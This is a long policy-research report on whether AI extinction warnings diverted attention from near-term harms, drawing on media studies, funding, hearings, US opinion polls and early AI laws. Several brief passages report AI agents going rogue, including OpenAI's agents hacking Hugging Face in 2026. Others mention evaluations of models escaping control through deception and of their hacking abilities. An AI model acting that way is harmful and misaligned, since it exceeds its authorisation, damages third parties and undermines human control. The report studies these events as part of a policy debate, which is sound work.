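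*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) compares articles from before and after ChatGPT's release. The share that used the language of danger rose from 37.7% to 44.8%, and journalists more often wrote of "AI risks" without saying which ones. This could support either side, since vague alarm may make readers more receptive to news about any particular harm, or it may leave them with nothing specific to ask politicians for. The comparison also cannot separate the effect of the extinction warnings from that of ChatGPT itself.

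*Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024), a small Swedish study, measures more directly which risks people wrote about as the debate grew. It covers 74 opinion articles about AI published in leading Swedish newspapers between 2000 and October 2023. Of these, 31 argued mainly about short-term risks, 11 about long-term or existential risks and 32 about no risk. The number of articles rose sharply after ChatGPT appeared, and the number on short-term risks rose most.

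Only a few people in Sweden were writing about extinction. One mathematician wrote four of the 11 articles on long-term risks, and politicians wrote none. One of the researchers, Moa Johansson, had a stake in the debate because she had co-written a February 2023 newspaper article whose title translates as "Scaremongering about AI hides the real problems". Other members of the team classified that article. The team's results give little support to the claim in its title, at least for Swedish opinion pages.

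Growth in the number of articles does not rule out distraction, however. Suppose coverage of AI triples while the share about discrimination falls from 13% to 10%. Newspapers would then publish more than twice as many articles on discrimination, but a critic could still say that they would have published even more without the talk of extinction. To test that claim, researchers would need monthly counts of articles on each harm and a way to estimate what journalists would have covered without the warnings.

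### Research and advocacy funding

The figures on funding are even more fragmentary. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), which criticises a leading argument for existential risk, reports that the Future of Life Institute received over $600 million to work on the problem. The paper dates the money to 2024, when the press reported on it. But Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, had donated it in 2021, so the warnings of 2023 cannot have attracted it.

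That sum is much larger than the grants to groups that work on present harms, but those groups did not lose support immediately after the warnings. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave $1.1 million over two years to DAIR, the institute that had published Gebru and her co-authors' reply to the pause letter. Its previous grant to DAIR, in 2021, had been $1 million over three years, so the yearly amount rose by about two-thirds. Ford also gave $1.33 million over three years to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI and had received $570,000 over five years in 2021. That November, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms.

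Swoboda and colleagues cite continued funding of this kind, along with steady or growing Google searches about AI ethics, as evidence that extinction warnings have not drawn attention away from near-term harms. But foundations often plan grants months ahead, so money awarded in 2023 may reflect earlier priorities. Interest in almost everything to do with AI was also growing that year, which may explain the searches. A proper test would need more than the handful of grants described here. It would compare yearly totals for work on extinction risk and on near-term harms through 2026, including government grants and companies' research budgets.

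### Hearings and summits

The clearest case of extinction risk taking up limited discussion time is the AI Safety Summit that the British government held in November 2023. Its organisers devoted three of the four roundtables on risk to subjects related to existential risk, and one to democracy, human rights and fairness. They said governments could address bias, misinformation and job losses better at home and through existing international talks than at the summit. This division of work may have been sensible, but it left people worried about those harms with less time at the meeting.

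The US Congress seems to have moved in the opposite direction that year. Chamber of Progress, a lobby group for technology companies, used a language model to analyse testimony from 28 congressional hearings on AI. According to its *Tech group uses AI to analyze AI hearing testimony from lawmakers* (2023), lawmakers began the year by playing deepfake audio and discussing a new federal agency, and ended it by examining specific harms and rules for particular industries. If the extinction statement in May had dominated the agenda, the hearings should have become less specific. However, the group has an interest in presenting the change as progress, since many of its corporate partners would rather avoid a new regulator.

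*What Washington Says About AGI* reports a broader survey, in which one AI model searched for public statements by every member of Congress and another scored them. About 20 members appeared to take human-level AI seriously, and seven of these were mainly concerned about losing a race with China. The search found no substantial statements on AI from 151 members. The scores are noisy, and the survey appears to predate the Hugging Face attack in July 2026, but it suggests that China drew much more of Congress's attention than extinction did.

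Lawmakers can also discuss both kinds of risk at one meeting. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), a news report republished by Representative Min's office, describes an April roundtable where the conversation turned to existential fears. Members also raised federal workers' use of chatbots with sensitive data, AI-generated pornography of real people and military systems that might refuse orders. This single example does not show how much time these subjects received or whether anyone followed them up.

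Critics have better evidence for their complaint about who gets to speak. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied a Senate subcommittee's hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024 and found that participants overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. This imbalance does not show that extinction warnings excluded tenants and workers harmed by automated decisions, since they could have been missing even if nobody had mentioned extinction.

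There is little evidence from other legislatures. The University of Helsinki's *Exploring parliamentary AI debates with computational text analysis* describes work on speeches in the British Parliament, but only from 2015 to 2022. To learn whether the warnings changed what members talked about, researchers would have to extend such work to the years after 2023 and count references to each type of harm. That count still would not show how officials in ministries and agencies divide their time.

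### Whether worries about AI reinforce each other

Some people think that worry about extinction increases concern about AI's other harms. Psychologists who study climate change call a similar idea affect generalisation, in which fear of one threat spreads to another. This seems especially plausible when both threats come from the same technology. Someone who learns that developers cannot fully control their systems has a reason to doubt those systems' medical advice as well as their long-term safety. Swoboda and colleagues add that the subject of existential risk naturally leads people to consider many ways AI could do damage and strengthens the case for regulating AI now.

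In the first Zurich study, people who had read about extinction rated AI's capacity to cause immediate harm 0.18 points higher, which is the best experimental evidence that such warnings raise concern about near-term harms. The rise on the same question was smaller in the third study and, after adjustment, could be due to chance. The effect is therefore about as uncertain as the fall in perceived impact. It may also apply only to some harms, since a warning about uncontrollable machines gives people little reason to think about artists' copyright or the wages of workers who label data.

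Even if worries about extinction and near-term harms reinforce each other, resources may not grow with them. A frightened public might persuade a government to enlarge its AI agency, which could then do more work on both kinds of risk. But if the budget stays the same, an agency with ten inspectors still has to choose between sending them to an AI laboratory and to companies that screen tenants.

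## How public concern and trust changed from 2022 to 2026

Polls cover all the years of the warnings, which experiments cannot do, but they also reflect everything else that happened in that time. More and more Americans name AI unprompted when asked what could wipe out humanity, but the share who agree that AI could endanger humankind was about the same in October 2026 as in August 2025. Opinion of AI's everyday effects also worsened, mostly before the summer of 2026. Few people trust the leaders of AI companies, although a growing number of people use AI.

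### Unprompted awareness of AI as an extinction risk

Since December 2022 the Existential Risk Observatory, which wants the public to know more about existential risks, has asked Americans to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years. It counts people as aware of AI risk if they list AI, robots or computers, but not if they write only "technology". Its *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports that 7% were aware in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025 and 34% in August 2026. The question doesn't mention AI, so nobody can name it just to agree with the pollster.

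With only 300 people in each survey, some of the change could be due to chance. The latest rise, from 24% to 34%, has a standard error of about 3.7 points, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 3 to 17 points. Awareness very probably rose, but perhaps by much less than 10 points.

The Observatory also offers weaker evidence that awareness is growing faster than before. Awareness rose by 1.25 points a month between the last two surveys, compared with 0.45 points a month in the 20 months before that. The difference of 0.8 points has a margin of error of about 1.1, so it could be due to chance.

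These margins assume a random sample, but the participants were paid volunteers on Prolific, so the real uncertainty is larger. Some clearly did not take the questions seriously, and the Observatory does not consider the 34% very meaningful by itself. If more people who follow AI news have joined Prolific since 2022, awareness would appear to rise even if nobody had changed their mind.

The timing of the surveys gives only limited support to the idea that famous warnings raise awareness. The one-sentence statement on extinction came out in May 2023, between the second and third surveys, but awareness rose by only 3 points between them, less than the margin of error of 5.5. The jump to 34% came before Coxon resigned from Anthropic and Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, so neither can have caused it. The Observatory guesses that awareness rose because people noticed how fast AI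 was improving and heard about the summer's rogue agents. But eight months passed between the last two surveys, so some of the rise may have happened in the spring, before anyone had heard of the Hugging Face attack.

### Worry when the pollster names the danger

Concern has been steadier in polls with direct questions about the danger. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 5 October 2026, 62% of registered voters said AI could get out of control and put the future of humankind at risk. The share was roughly the same in August 2025, according to CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*. Between the two polls, Yudkowsky and Soares published their book, OpenAI's agents hacked another company, and most Americans followed the news of AI companies asking for a slowdown. These events do not appear to have persuaded many more people that AI could endanger humanity.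 A small rise could have gone undetected, because two polls of about 1,200 people each cannot reliably detect a change of less than about 4 points.

The two results are compatible, because agreeing with a statement is easier than thinking of it. Someone who grew up with the *Terminator* films may have agreed for decades that AI could end badly, yet listed nuclear war, an asteroid and a pandemic when asked about extinction in 2022. If the same person listed AI in 2026, the Observatory's figure would rise and the Reuters/Ipsos figure would not. On this reading, recent events have mostly reminded people of a fear they already had. The comparison is rough, since one series covers Prolific users and the other a sample of voters.

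The share of people who seem worried also depends on the question. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival (38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned). Two weeks earlier, The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported a poll in which about two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk. People can reasonably worry about a disaster they consider unlikely, as Price argued, so these results don't mean that most people expect to die. In Bullock and colleagues' 2023 survey, the average response to the statement that AI is likely to cause human extinction was 3.86 on a seven-point scale, slightly on the side of disagreement.

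Americans also worry more about people using AI to cause harm than about AI causing harm on its own. In the same Quinnipiac poll, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a survey of 2,051 adults in mid-September, similarly found that most people worried that AI would act on its own to harm people, and even more worried that people would use it to harm others. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument that a superintelligence would pursue its own aims therefore concerns a danger that worries the public less than human misuse of AI does.

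People can worry about AI without ranking it high among the problems they care about. In August 2026, Ipsos (2026) asked 1,215 Americans to name the most important problem facing the country. The economy and jobs came first with 22%, followed by threats to democracy with 13% and corruption with 11%. AI was not among the 14 problems in the results, and only 7% of answers fell under "Other", so few people can have put AI first. Some of those who answered "jobs" may have had AI in mind. The poll also came before September's warnings. To show whether those warnings made people rank AI higher, pollsters would need to repeat the question for several months with AI as a separate answer.

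### When opinion of AI's everyday effects got worse

Quinnipiac has asked three times whether AI will do more harm than good in people's daily lives. The share who expected more harm rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026, according to The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less*. This 11-point rise is too large to be sampling error, since the March poll had a margin of 3.3 points, and it happened before OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. Between March and September 2026, the public heard the most widely reported warnings since 2023, but the share in September was 53%, which the pollsters described as little changed.

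Critics who blame extinction warnings for the public's negative view of AI have to explain why opinion worsened most in a year with fewer warnings. This doesn't show that warnings have no effect on such opinions. Yudkowsky and Soares published their book in the period when the figure rose. The September poll may also have come too early to catch a slow change, or good news about AI may have offset the bad.

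Other polls suggest a gradual change at most. The Straits Times reported that in a September Reuters/Ipsos survey, 39% said AI was having a negative effect on society and 11% a positive one. The 39% was the highest since the question was introduced in March, but only three points above August's, which is within the margin of error for two polls of that size. In Britain, YouGov published an article titled *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* after a week of warnings that month. A poll taken then may record a brief reaction, so it would need repeating some months later to show a lasting shift.

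Opinion also changed less than one might expect in the first three years after ChatGPT. Eom, Mackey and colleagues surveyed 2,519 American adults in October 2025 for *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They found mixed views of AI's risks and benefits, similar to those in their 2022 report. On a five-level scale, 48.6% placed the risk to society in the top two levels, but only 24.1% placed the risk to themselves there. More people agreed that using AI in science and technology would make life better for the average person (45.4%) than agreed it would make life worse (34.9%).

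That result is much more favorable than Quinnipiac's, although less than six months separated the October survey from the March poll. The wording probably explains the difference. Eom and colleagues asked about AI in science and technology, after a description that mentioned medical research and music recommendations, while Quinnipiac asked about AI in people's daily lives. Treating the two results as a trend would suggest a collapse in public opinion that probably did not happen.

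Answers on the pace of development vary for a similar reason. Bull (2026) reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that 64% of Americans held that view in an October AP-NORC poll. In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% said a slowdown would be good and 13% said it would be bad, while the rest were unsure or did not answer. When Quinnipiac offered four options for AI companies, 47% chose slowing down and 30% chose stopping development of powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News found that very few people wanted to stop AI completely, mainly because most thought the country had to compete with China and hoped for medical discoveries. This may not contradict the Quinnipiac result, because the 30% chose to stop only until safety could be evaluated.

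### Low trust and rising use

In 2026, Americans' distrust was plainest toward the people who run AI companies. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% had little or no trust in them, with 45% answering none at all and 29% "not so much". Only 3% had a lot. In a May CBS News survey, large majorities thought the companies promoted AI to gain more power and to replace human workers, according to *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026). Smaller majorities also thought the companies wanted to advance science or make everyday tasks easier.

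Americans nevertheless used AI more. The Decoder reported that between April 2025 and March 2026, the share who used it for research rose from 37% to 51%, and the share who had never used it fell from 33% to 27%. By the end of that period, one in five asked it for medical advice. The share who trusted information from AI most or almost all of the time stayed at about 21%. The excessive belief in chatbots that Gebru and her co-authors feared did not appear on a large scale that year, and neither did the avoidance of AI products that worried Thierer and Andreessen. Either could still have occurred among a minority, or other factors could have masked it.

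Trust in AI's answers stayed flat, but Laughlin's surveys suggest that overall trust in AI fell over a similar period. Someone may find a chatbot as accurate as it was last year but worry more about what its makers will do with it.

Using a product one distrusts isn't necessarily foolish either. A student who asks a chatbot for sources, for example, can check them. Of those Quinnipiac surveyed in March, 76% said they could trust AI's information only sometimes or hardly ever. Trusting a tool "sometimes" is close to what O'Neill means by well-placed trust if the tool is often right but occasionally invents facts. Many people don't need scientists to warn them about chatbots because they have learned from experience that chatbots make mistakes. In a survey by Eom and colleagues, 53.3% of respondents had seen AI give a wrong answer that sounded real.

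Familiarity with AI does not seem to make people comfortable with it. Quinnipiac's pollsters found in March that the youngest adults knew AI tools best, yet 81% of them expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, compared with 66% of baby boomers. Eom and colleagues also found that people aged 18 to 25 were the most likely to rate the risk to society at one of the top two levels (57.4%), and people over 65 were the least likely (44.1%).

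The evidence is less clear on whether concern about AI has weakened trust in science. Eom and colleagues grouped people by how much authority they grant science, based on their trust in scientific knowledge, respect for scientists' role in public decisions and confidence that science benefits society. In the group that granted it most, 74.9% supported research involving AI, compared with 50.2% in the group that granted it least. Yet the two groups were almost equally likely to consider AI very risky for society (48.4% and 52.9%). They differed much more over its benefits, with 36.6% of the first group and 18.0% of the second rating them highly. Many Americans evidently see a serious risk in AI and still have confidence in science, but a single survey cannot show whether AI caused others to lose it.

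The best long-running evidence on AI scientists comes from a national panel at the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg centre, which has followed American adults since 2023. The 2025 analysis *Public Perceptions of AI Science and Scientists Relatively More Negative* found that respondents thought worse of AI scientists than of other scientists, but that their opinions were less political. Ideology and the media people follow predicted views of climate science and of science in general much better than views of AI. Because the analysis compares kinds of scientists rather than years, it does not show whether AI scientists lost trust after the warnings of 2023. Separate results for each year could show whether trust in AI scientists fell while trust in climate scientists held, as one would expect if the warnings had reduced trust only in the people who gave them.

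| What pollsters asked Americans | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Names AI, unprompted, as an extinction risk (Existential Risk Observatory) | 24%, December 2025 | 34%, August 2026 |
| AI could put humankind's future at risk (CNA) | Roughly the same, August 2025 | 62%, October 2026 |
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life (The Decoder; Quinnipiac University Poll) | 44%, April 2025; 55%, March 2026 | 53%, September 2026 |
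| Trusts AI's information most or almost all of the time (The Decoder) | About 21%, April 2025 | 21%, March 2026 |
| Uses AI for research (The Decoder) | 37%, April 2025 | 51%, March 2026 |
| Expects AI to reduce the number of jobs (The Decoder) | 56%, April 2025 | 70%, March 2026 |

### Other explanations for the change

Worry about jobs is the strongest alternative to the warnings as an explanation for growing pessimism about AI. Over the same 11 months, the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose by 14 points and the share who expected it to do more harm than good rose by 11. By October 2026, 84% of voters saw AI as a threat to American workers, compared with 74% for competition from foreign workers, 73% for large corporations and 60% for illegal immigration. CBS News found in September that people who expected AI to take jobs were also more pessimistic about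 it in other ways, while age and party made little difference. Pessimism about AI could also make people expect job losses, so the link does not prove that worry about jobs came first.

The agent attacks of summer 2026 plausibly explain the rise in unprompted awareness, but not the earlier rise in expected harm. Data centres have annoyed people nearby with noise and higher electricity bills, and both parties have complained about them. Companies' conduct also matters. In Quinnipiac's March poll, only 5% thought that organisations representing their interests were leading AI's development. Blaze Media's opinion column *AI’s PR is in the toilet* cites an NBC News survey in which 26% of registered voters felt positive about AI and 46% negative. It blames science fiction, the flood of low-quality AI-generated content online, older grievances against big technology firms, and the industry's own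 forecasts, such as Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance of extinction-level harm in the coming decades. The column offers no way to tell how much each cause contributed.

Some of these causes cannot be fully separated, even in principle. Amodei's September essay drew on the Hugging Face attack, so its readers encountered an incident and a warning together. Companies' forecasts of mass unemployment are also warnings, though not about extinction. A news report on an escaped AI agent is likely to quote someone who has been predicting such an event for years.

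Better data could still help identify why public concern changed. Pollsters would need to ask the same people the same questions every month, covering several worries at once. A warning about extinction should mainly raise concern about loss of control. News of layoffs should raise concern about jobs, especially among people whose work AI can do, and a new data centre should affect its neighbours more than people in the next state. If every kind of concern rose together in every area, a general dislike of AI or its makers would be a likelier cause than any one message. Pollsters could also ask people to explain their worries in their own words before offering a list of possible reasons.

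Surveys under way when a warning appears are especially useful, because researchers can compare people interviewed just before with people interviewed just after. The survey that Bullock and colleagues analysed is one candidate, since it ran from May to July 2023 and the statement on extinction appeared on 30 May. The data are public, so if the file records when each person answered, anyone can check whether perceived extinction risk rose in June. The check would have to allow for possible differences between early and late respondents, and with 1,099 respondents it would miss a small effect.

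Comparing countries could also help identify why opinion worsened. The 2023 and 2026 warnings reached many countries at roughly the same time, but layoffs and new data centres did not. If opinion worsened about as much in countries without layoffs or new data centres as in countries with them, the warnings or the agent attacks would be more plausible causes. This comparison would require polls with identical wording in every country, and few of the surveys described here meet that requirement.

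### How trust relates to demand for regulation

People who distrust AI companies have a reason to want rules, because they doubt that the companies will be careful without them. But distrust of government is a reason to oppose rules, because people who consider officials incompetent or corrupt may expect the rules they write and enforce to do nothing, or to do harm. If extinction warnings lowered trust in both companies and government, the two effects on support for regulation might partly cancel out.

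Bullock and colleagues tested this on 1,099 Americans in 2023. They measured support for slowing AI development and for banning some advanced systems, along with trust in governments, AI companies and AI technologies. Their measure of perceived risk combined extinction with harm to oneself, to the country and to future generations. The table shows how each attitude related to support for a slowdown. A figure of 0.23 means that people one standard deviation higher on the attitude were 0.23 standard deviations more supportive.

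| Attitude | By itself | With other kinds of trust held constant | With perceived risk held constant too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in government, three questions | −0.05 | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| Trust in government, one question | −0.28 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.41 | −0.27 | −0.14 |
| Trust in AI technologies | −0.46 | −0.37 | −0.18 |
| Perceived risk | 0.60 | | 0.49 |

The last two columns also control for age, sex, income, education, race, politics and exposure to AI. As expected, distrust of companies goes with support for a slowdown in every column. Trust in government goes with more support for a slowdown only when the researchers compare people with the same level of trust in AI companies and technologies. Without that adjustment, people who trusted government more were no more supportive of a slowdown, and on the single question about trust they were clearly less supportive.

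The sign changes because people who trust one institution tend to trust others. Trust in government on the three questions correlated at 0.50 with trust in companies, so many people who trusted officials to regulate also trusted companies to behave responsibly, and saw less need for rules. A rough calculation using only these two kinds of trust gives a figure for government, adjusted for trust in companies, of (−0.05 + 0.41 × 0.50) / (1 − 0.50²), or about 0.21, close to the 0.23 from the full analysis.

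The same calculation for the single question, which correlates at 0.68 with trust in companies, gives almost exactly zero. The single question asked how much people trusted governments as part of the AI system. The other two asked whether governments have the power to regulate AI and to enforce the rules effectively. People's trust in governments averaged 3.1 out of 7, but they rated governments' ability to enforce rules at 4.8. Support for a slowdown may therefore depend more on believing that regulation would work than on trusting the government.

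A much larger study found a weaker role for trust. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Average agreement that AI requires regulation was 5.28 out of 7, ranging from 4.77 in India to 5.59 in China. People with high trust in government scored 0.12 points higher than those with low trust (95% confidence interval about −0.03 to 0.28). People with high trust in technology firms scored 0.13 points higher than those with low trust (about −0.02 to 0.29). Neither difference is clearly distinguishable from zero, and the theory predicts the opposite direction for technology firms. People who saw AI as a high risk scored 0.63 points higher than those who saw it as a low risk.

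Trust did matter to whom people wanted to write the rules for AI. Lundgren and Tallberg showed each participant nine pairs of imaginary proposals that varied in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms would write the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international. People were about 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed at safety rather than innovation, and about 3 points more likely if governments rather than firms would write the rules. The preference for government was stronger among people who trusted government and weaker among people who trusted technology firms, though they too slightly preferred government. These comparisons by trust are less reliable than the main results because the researchers had not planned them in advance.

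The two studies covered quite different policies, which may explain much of their disagreement. A slowdown or a ban would stop companies from doing what they want, so people who trust the companies have reason to object. "AI requires regulation" could mean anything from a safety test to a ban, so someone who trusts technology firms can easily agree with it, especially when the firms say they want rules themselves. Lundgren and Tallberg also asked about confidence in government and technology companies in general, while Bullock and colleagues asked about trust in them in connection with AI.

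Another possible reason is that people who distrust companies see AI as riskier, which leads them to want rules. An analysis that holds perceived risk constant hides that part of the effect. Bullock and colleagues' figures fit this explanation, because the link between trust in companies and opposition to bans disappeared once they included perceived risk. Lundgren and Tallberg could test it by repeating their analysis without the question about risk. Neither survey can show which attitude came first, since people who already want AI banned may report more risk and less trust as a result.

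Of the attitudes that each study measured, perceived risk was the strongest predictor of support for regulation, and German data are consistent with this. Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli's *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) modelled data from a telephone survey of 1,506 people in June 2023, four weeks after the extinction statement. About 70% feared that AI would become uncontrollable. Of those who strongly agreed that it would, 48% thought the European Union's planned AI rules were not strict enough, compared with 17% of those who strongly disagreed. Because 90% of all respondents wanted some legal requirements for AI, fear of losing control had more to do with how strict people wanted the rules to be than with whether they wanted any.

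If warnings increase demand for regulation, they probably do so mainly by making AI seem more dangerous, and less through any loss of trust in companies. It is unclear how much talk of extinction would contribute to this. Bullock and colleagues' measure combined extinction with three more general kinds of harm, so someone worried only about fraud could score quite highly on it. The same person could score highly on Lundgren and Tallberg's measure, which asked only whether AI was an opportunity or a risk to society.

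American polls from 2026 show little sign that distrust of government has reduced the demand for rules. In May, two-thirds of Americans told CBS News that government policy would probably or certainly fail to ensure that AI is used appropriately. In October, 57% of voters said the Trump administration was not taking AI's risks seriously enough, or at all, and 54% said the same of Congress. Yet in September, 86% supported making AI developers meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 91% thought it important for the country to have guardrails. Most Democrats (80%) and Republicans (61%) favoured stricter regulation.

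The word "independent" may have attracted people who would not trust officials to set the standards. The polls also measured distrust among voters who think Congress is ignoring AI and want it to do more. Pollsters who ask only whether the government takes AI seriously will find many such voters, but learn little about those who want Congress to do less because they think it would write a foolish law.

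## Whether catastrophic-risk concerns produced poorly informed rules

Fear of an AI catastrophe influenced some of the first government measures on advanced AI, but the measures that took effect were milder than Thierer and Andreessen feared. Companies had to test or report on their largest models, and no government stopped anyone from building one. The clearest failing so far is that California's law on catastrophic AI risk was too narrow to require OpenAI to report that its agents had hacked Hugging Face in July 2026. The legislatures that debated catastrophe also passed many laws on deepfakes, privacy and children in the same years, which is evidence against the sweeping version of the distraction hypothesis.

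### How to recognise a poorly informed rule

Some faults in a rule don't depend on whether AI is as dangerous as the warnings suggest. Drafters were poorly informed if they relied on claims contradicted by evidence available at the time. A rule fails by its drafters' own standard if it misses the danger they meant to address. Hanna and Bender's complaint is justified if lawmakers wrote rules on catastrophe instead of rules on near-term harms, and Thierer's is justified if the costs fell on small firms and open-source developers.

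These faults would count against extinction warnings only if the warnings influenced the rule. The best evidence of influence is what officials said at the time and who helped them write the text. The wording of the laws is weaker evidence, because legislators who worry about extinction usually write about "catastrophic risk", which can also cover smaller disasters. California's definition starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. A terrorist using a chatbot could cause that much harm without an AI escaping human control.

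### The Bletchley summit and the AI Safety Institute

The influence of the extinction warnings is easiest to document in Britain. A week before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak quoted the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction in a speech and said that humanity might, in the most extreme cases, lose control of AI completely. But he called those cases unlikely and told people not to lose sleep over them. He also declined to rush into regulation, asking how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not fully understand.

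The summit imposed no duties. Representatives of 28 countries, including the United States and China, and of the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable models had "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration also mentioned bias and privacy. Britain turned its AI taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, whose staff test advanced models with the developers' permission. Ian Hogarth, who had wanted governments to confine work on "God-like AI", led the taskforce and then chaired the institute, but neither body had the power to confine any AI work.

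Voluntary testing started slowly. Politico reported in April 2024 that several leading developers had yet to let the institute examine their models before release. Two years later the institute, by then renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI), was publishing results that other governments used. California legislators cited its evaluation of the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in a briefing paper for an August 2026 hearing. AISI's *More compute, more capability* describes how an AI agent's measured ability changes with the amount of computing it can use during a test, and how a strict limit can make the agent look less capable than it is.

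Sunak's government therefore responded to a danger it did not understand by paying people to study it, which is difficult to call a poorly informed rule. The better complaint about the Bletchley summit is that its agenda gave most of the discussion of risk to subjects close to existential risk.

### The US executive order

President Biden went further on 30 October 2023, two days before the summit. He used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to make companies report on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (single calculations, such as additions or multiplications). Developers had to tell the government about the training, how they protected the model from theft and the results of red-team tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower. Companies that exceeded the threshold could still train and release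 any model they liked.

Existential-risk arguments shaped the order, although it does not mention extinction. Its drafters described the models of concern by three dangerous abilities: helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, carrying out powerful cyberattacks, and escaping human control through deception. People had discussed the last mainly as an existential risk. In December 2023 Politico reported that researchers at RAND, a think tank, had helped draft the reporting rules, and that RAND had received more than $15 million that year from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds much of the work on existential risk. Fiction may also have played a part. Bruce Reed, then deputy White House chief of staff, told the Associated Press that Biden had found more to worry about after watching a *Mission: Impossible* film whose villain is a rogue AI.

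In October 2023 there was little public evidence that any model had these abilities, but by 2026 the evidence on cyberattacks was strong. *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's briefing paper for the August hearing, describes how Mythos found and exploited unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, including one that had been in OpenBSD, a security-focused operating system, for 27 years. A requirement to report test results was a sensible way to find out whether such abilities were coming. It also fits Price's argument that governments should investigate a possible disaster before anyone has proved it likely.

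The reporting rules had little time to do good or harm. The Commerce Department proposed permanent rules in September 2024 but had not finished them when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Most of the order dealt with other subjects, including discrimination, workers' rights, privacy and the government's own use of AI. For example, Biden's staff asked for guidance on software that screens tenants, and the housing department published it in 2024. Hanna and Bender could reasonably answer that guidance is much weaker than a law, though this was also true of the rest of the order.

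### Europe's duties for models with systemic risk

The European Union's AI Act began as a law about near-term harms. The draft of April 2021 covered uses of AI such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, and set no separate duties for general-purpose models. The Future of Life Institute lobbied for the Act to cover these models well before it published the pause letter. After ChatGPT appeared, many others wanted this too. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, quoted the statement on extinction to the European Parliament. France, Germany and Italy resisted binding duties that autumn, partly to protect their own AI companies, and negotiators reached a compromise in December.

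Under the compromise, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to carry "systemic risk". Its provider must test it, including by red teaming, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and guard the model against theft. In the preamble, legislators listed weapons, cyberattacks, models that copy themselves and loss of human control as examples of systemic risk, alongside discrimination, disinformation and threats to privacy. Because the list is so broad, it is hard to separate the influence of the extinction warnings from that of other worries about ChatGPT.

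Experts narrowed the list when they turned it into practical guidance. The code of practice of July 2025, which companies can follow to show that they comply, names four risks that every provider of such a model must examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Providers must also consider effects on fundamental rights, but discrimination is not one of the four. This gives some support to the modest version of the distraction hypothesis, in which concern about catastrophe displaces other subjects in particular documents. The omission matters less than it might because the Act deals with discrimination mainly through separate rules on hiring, credit and other high-risk uses.

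The duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It is too early to say whether the duties have prevented anything.

### California's vetoed bill and its successor

SB 1047, a 2024 California bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, came closest to what Thierer feared. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut the model down completely and hire outside auditors. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which meant mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from causes such as cyberattacks. The attorney general could have sued developers.

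This bill also had the most direct connection to the extinction warnings. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored it, and Hinton and Bengio supported it publicly. Eight California members of Congress took the unusual step of opposing a state bill, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). One of them, Zoe Lofgren, complained that the bill was heavily skewed towards hypothetical existential risks and largely ignored misinformation, discrimination and deepfakes.

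When Governor Newsom vetoed the bill that September, he wrote that AI rules should rest on empirical evidence and that focusing on the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. He asked a group of experts for advice. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, drew on empirical research, the history of other technologies, and modelling and simulations. The next month, Senator Scott Wiener expanded a smaller bill, SB 53, based on their recommendations, as he described in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Newsom signed it in September.

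SB 53 applies mainly to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish their safety practices and give the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The law protects employees who report dangers. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to the authorities within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat.

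*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, defends the law as a way to gather evidence for later legislation. Legislators who act early may entrench rules that do not work, but if they wait for proof, the damage may come first. A law that makes companies disclose what they know produces evidence for the next law. This is a good answer to the criticism that the rules were poorly informed, because the law is meant to supply the missing information. Some of the people who wrote or advised on the report have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI or the state office that receives the incident reports, so they are not neutral judges of the law. But legislators in New York and Illinois have copied the law's approach.

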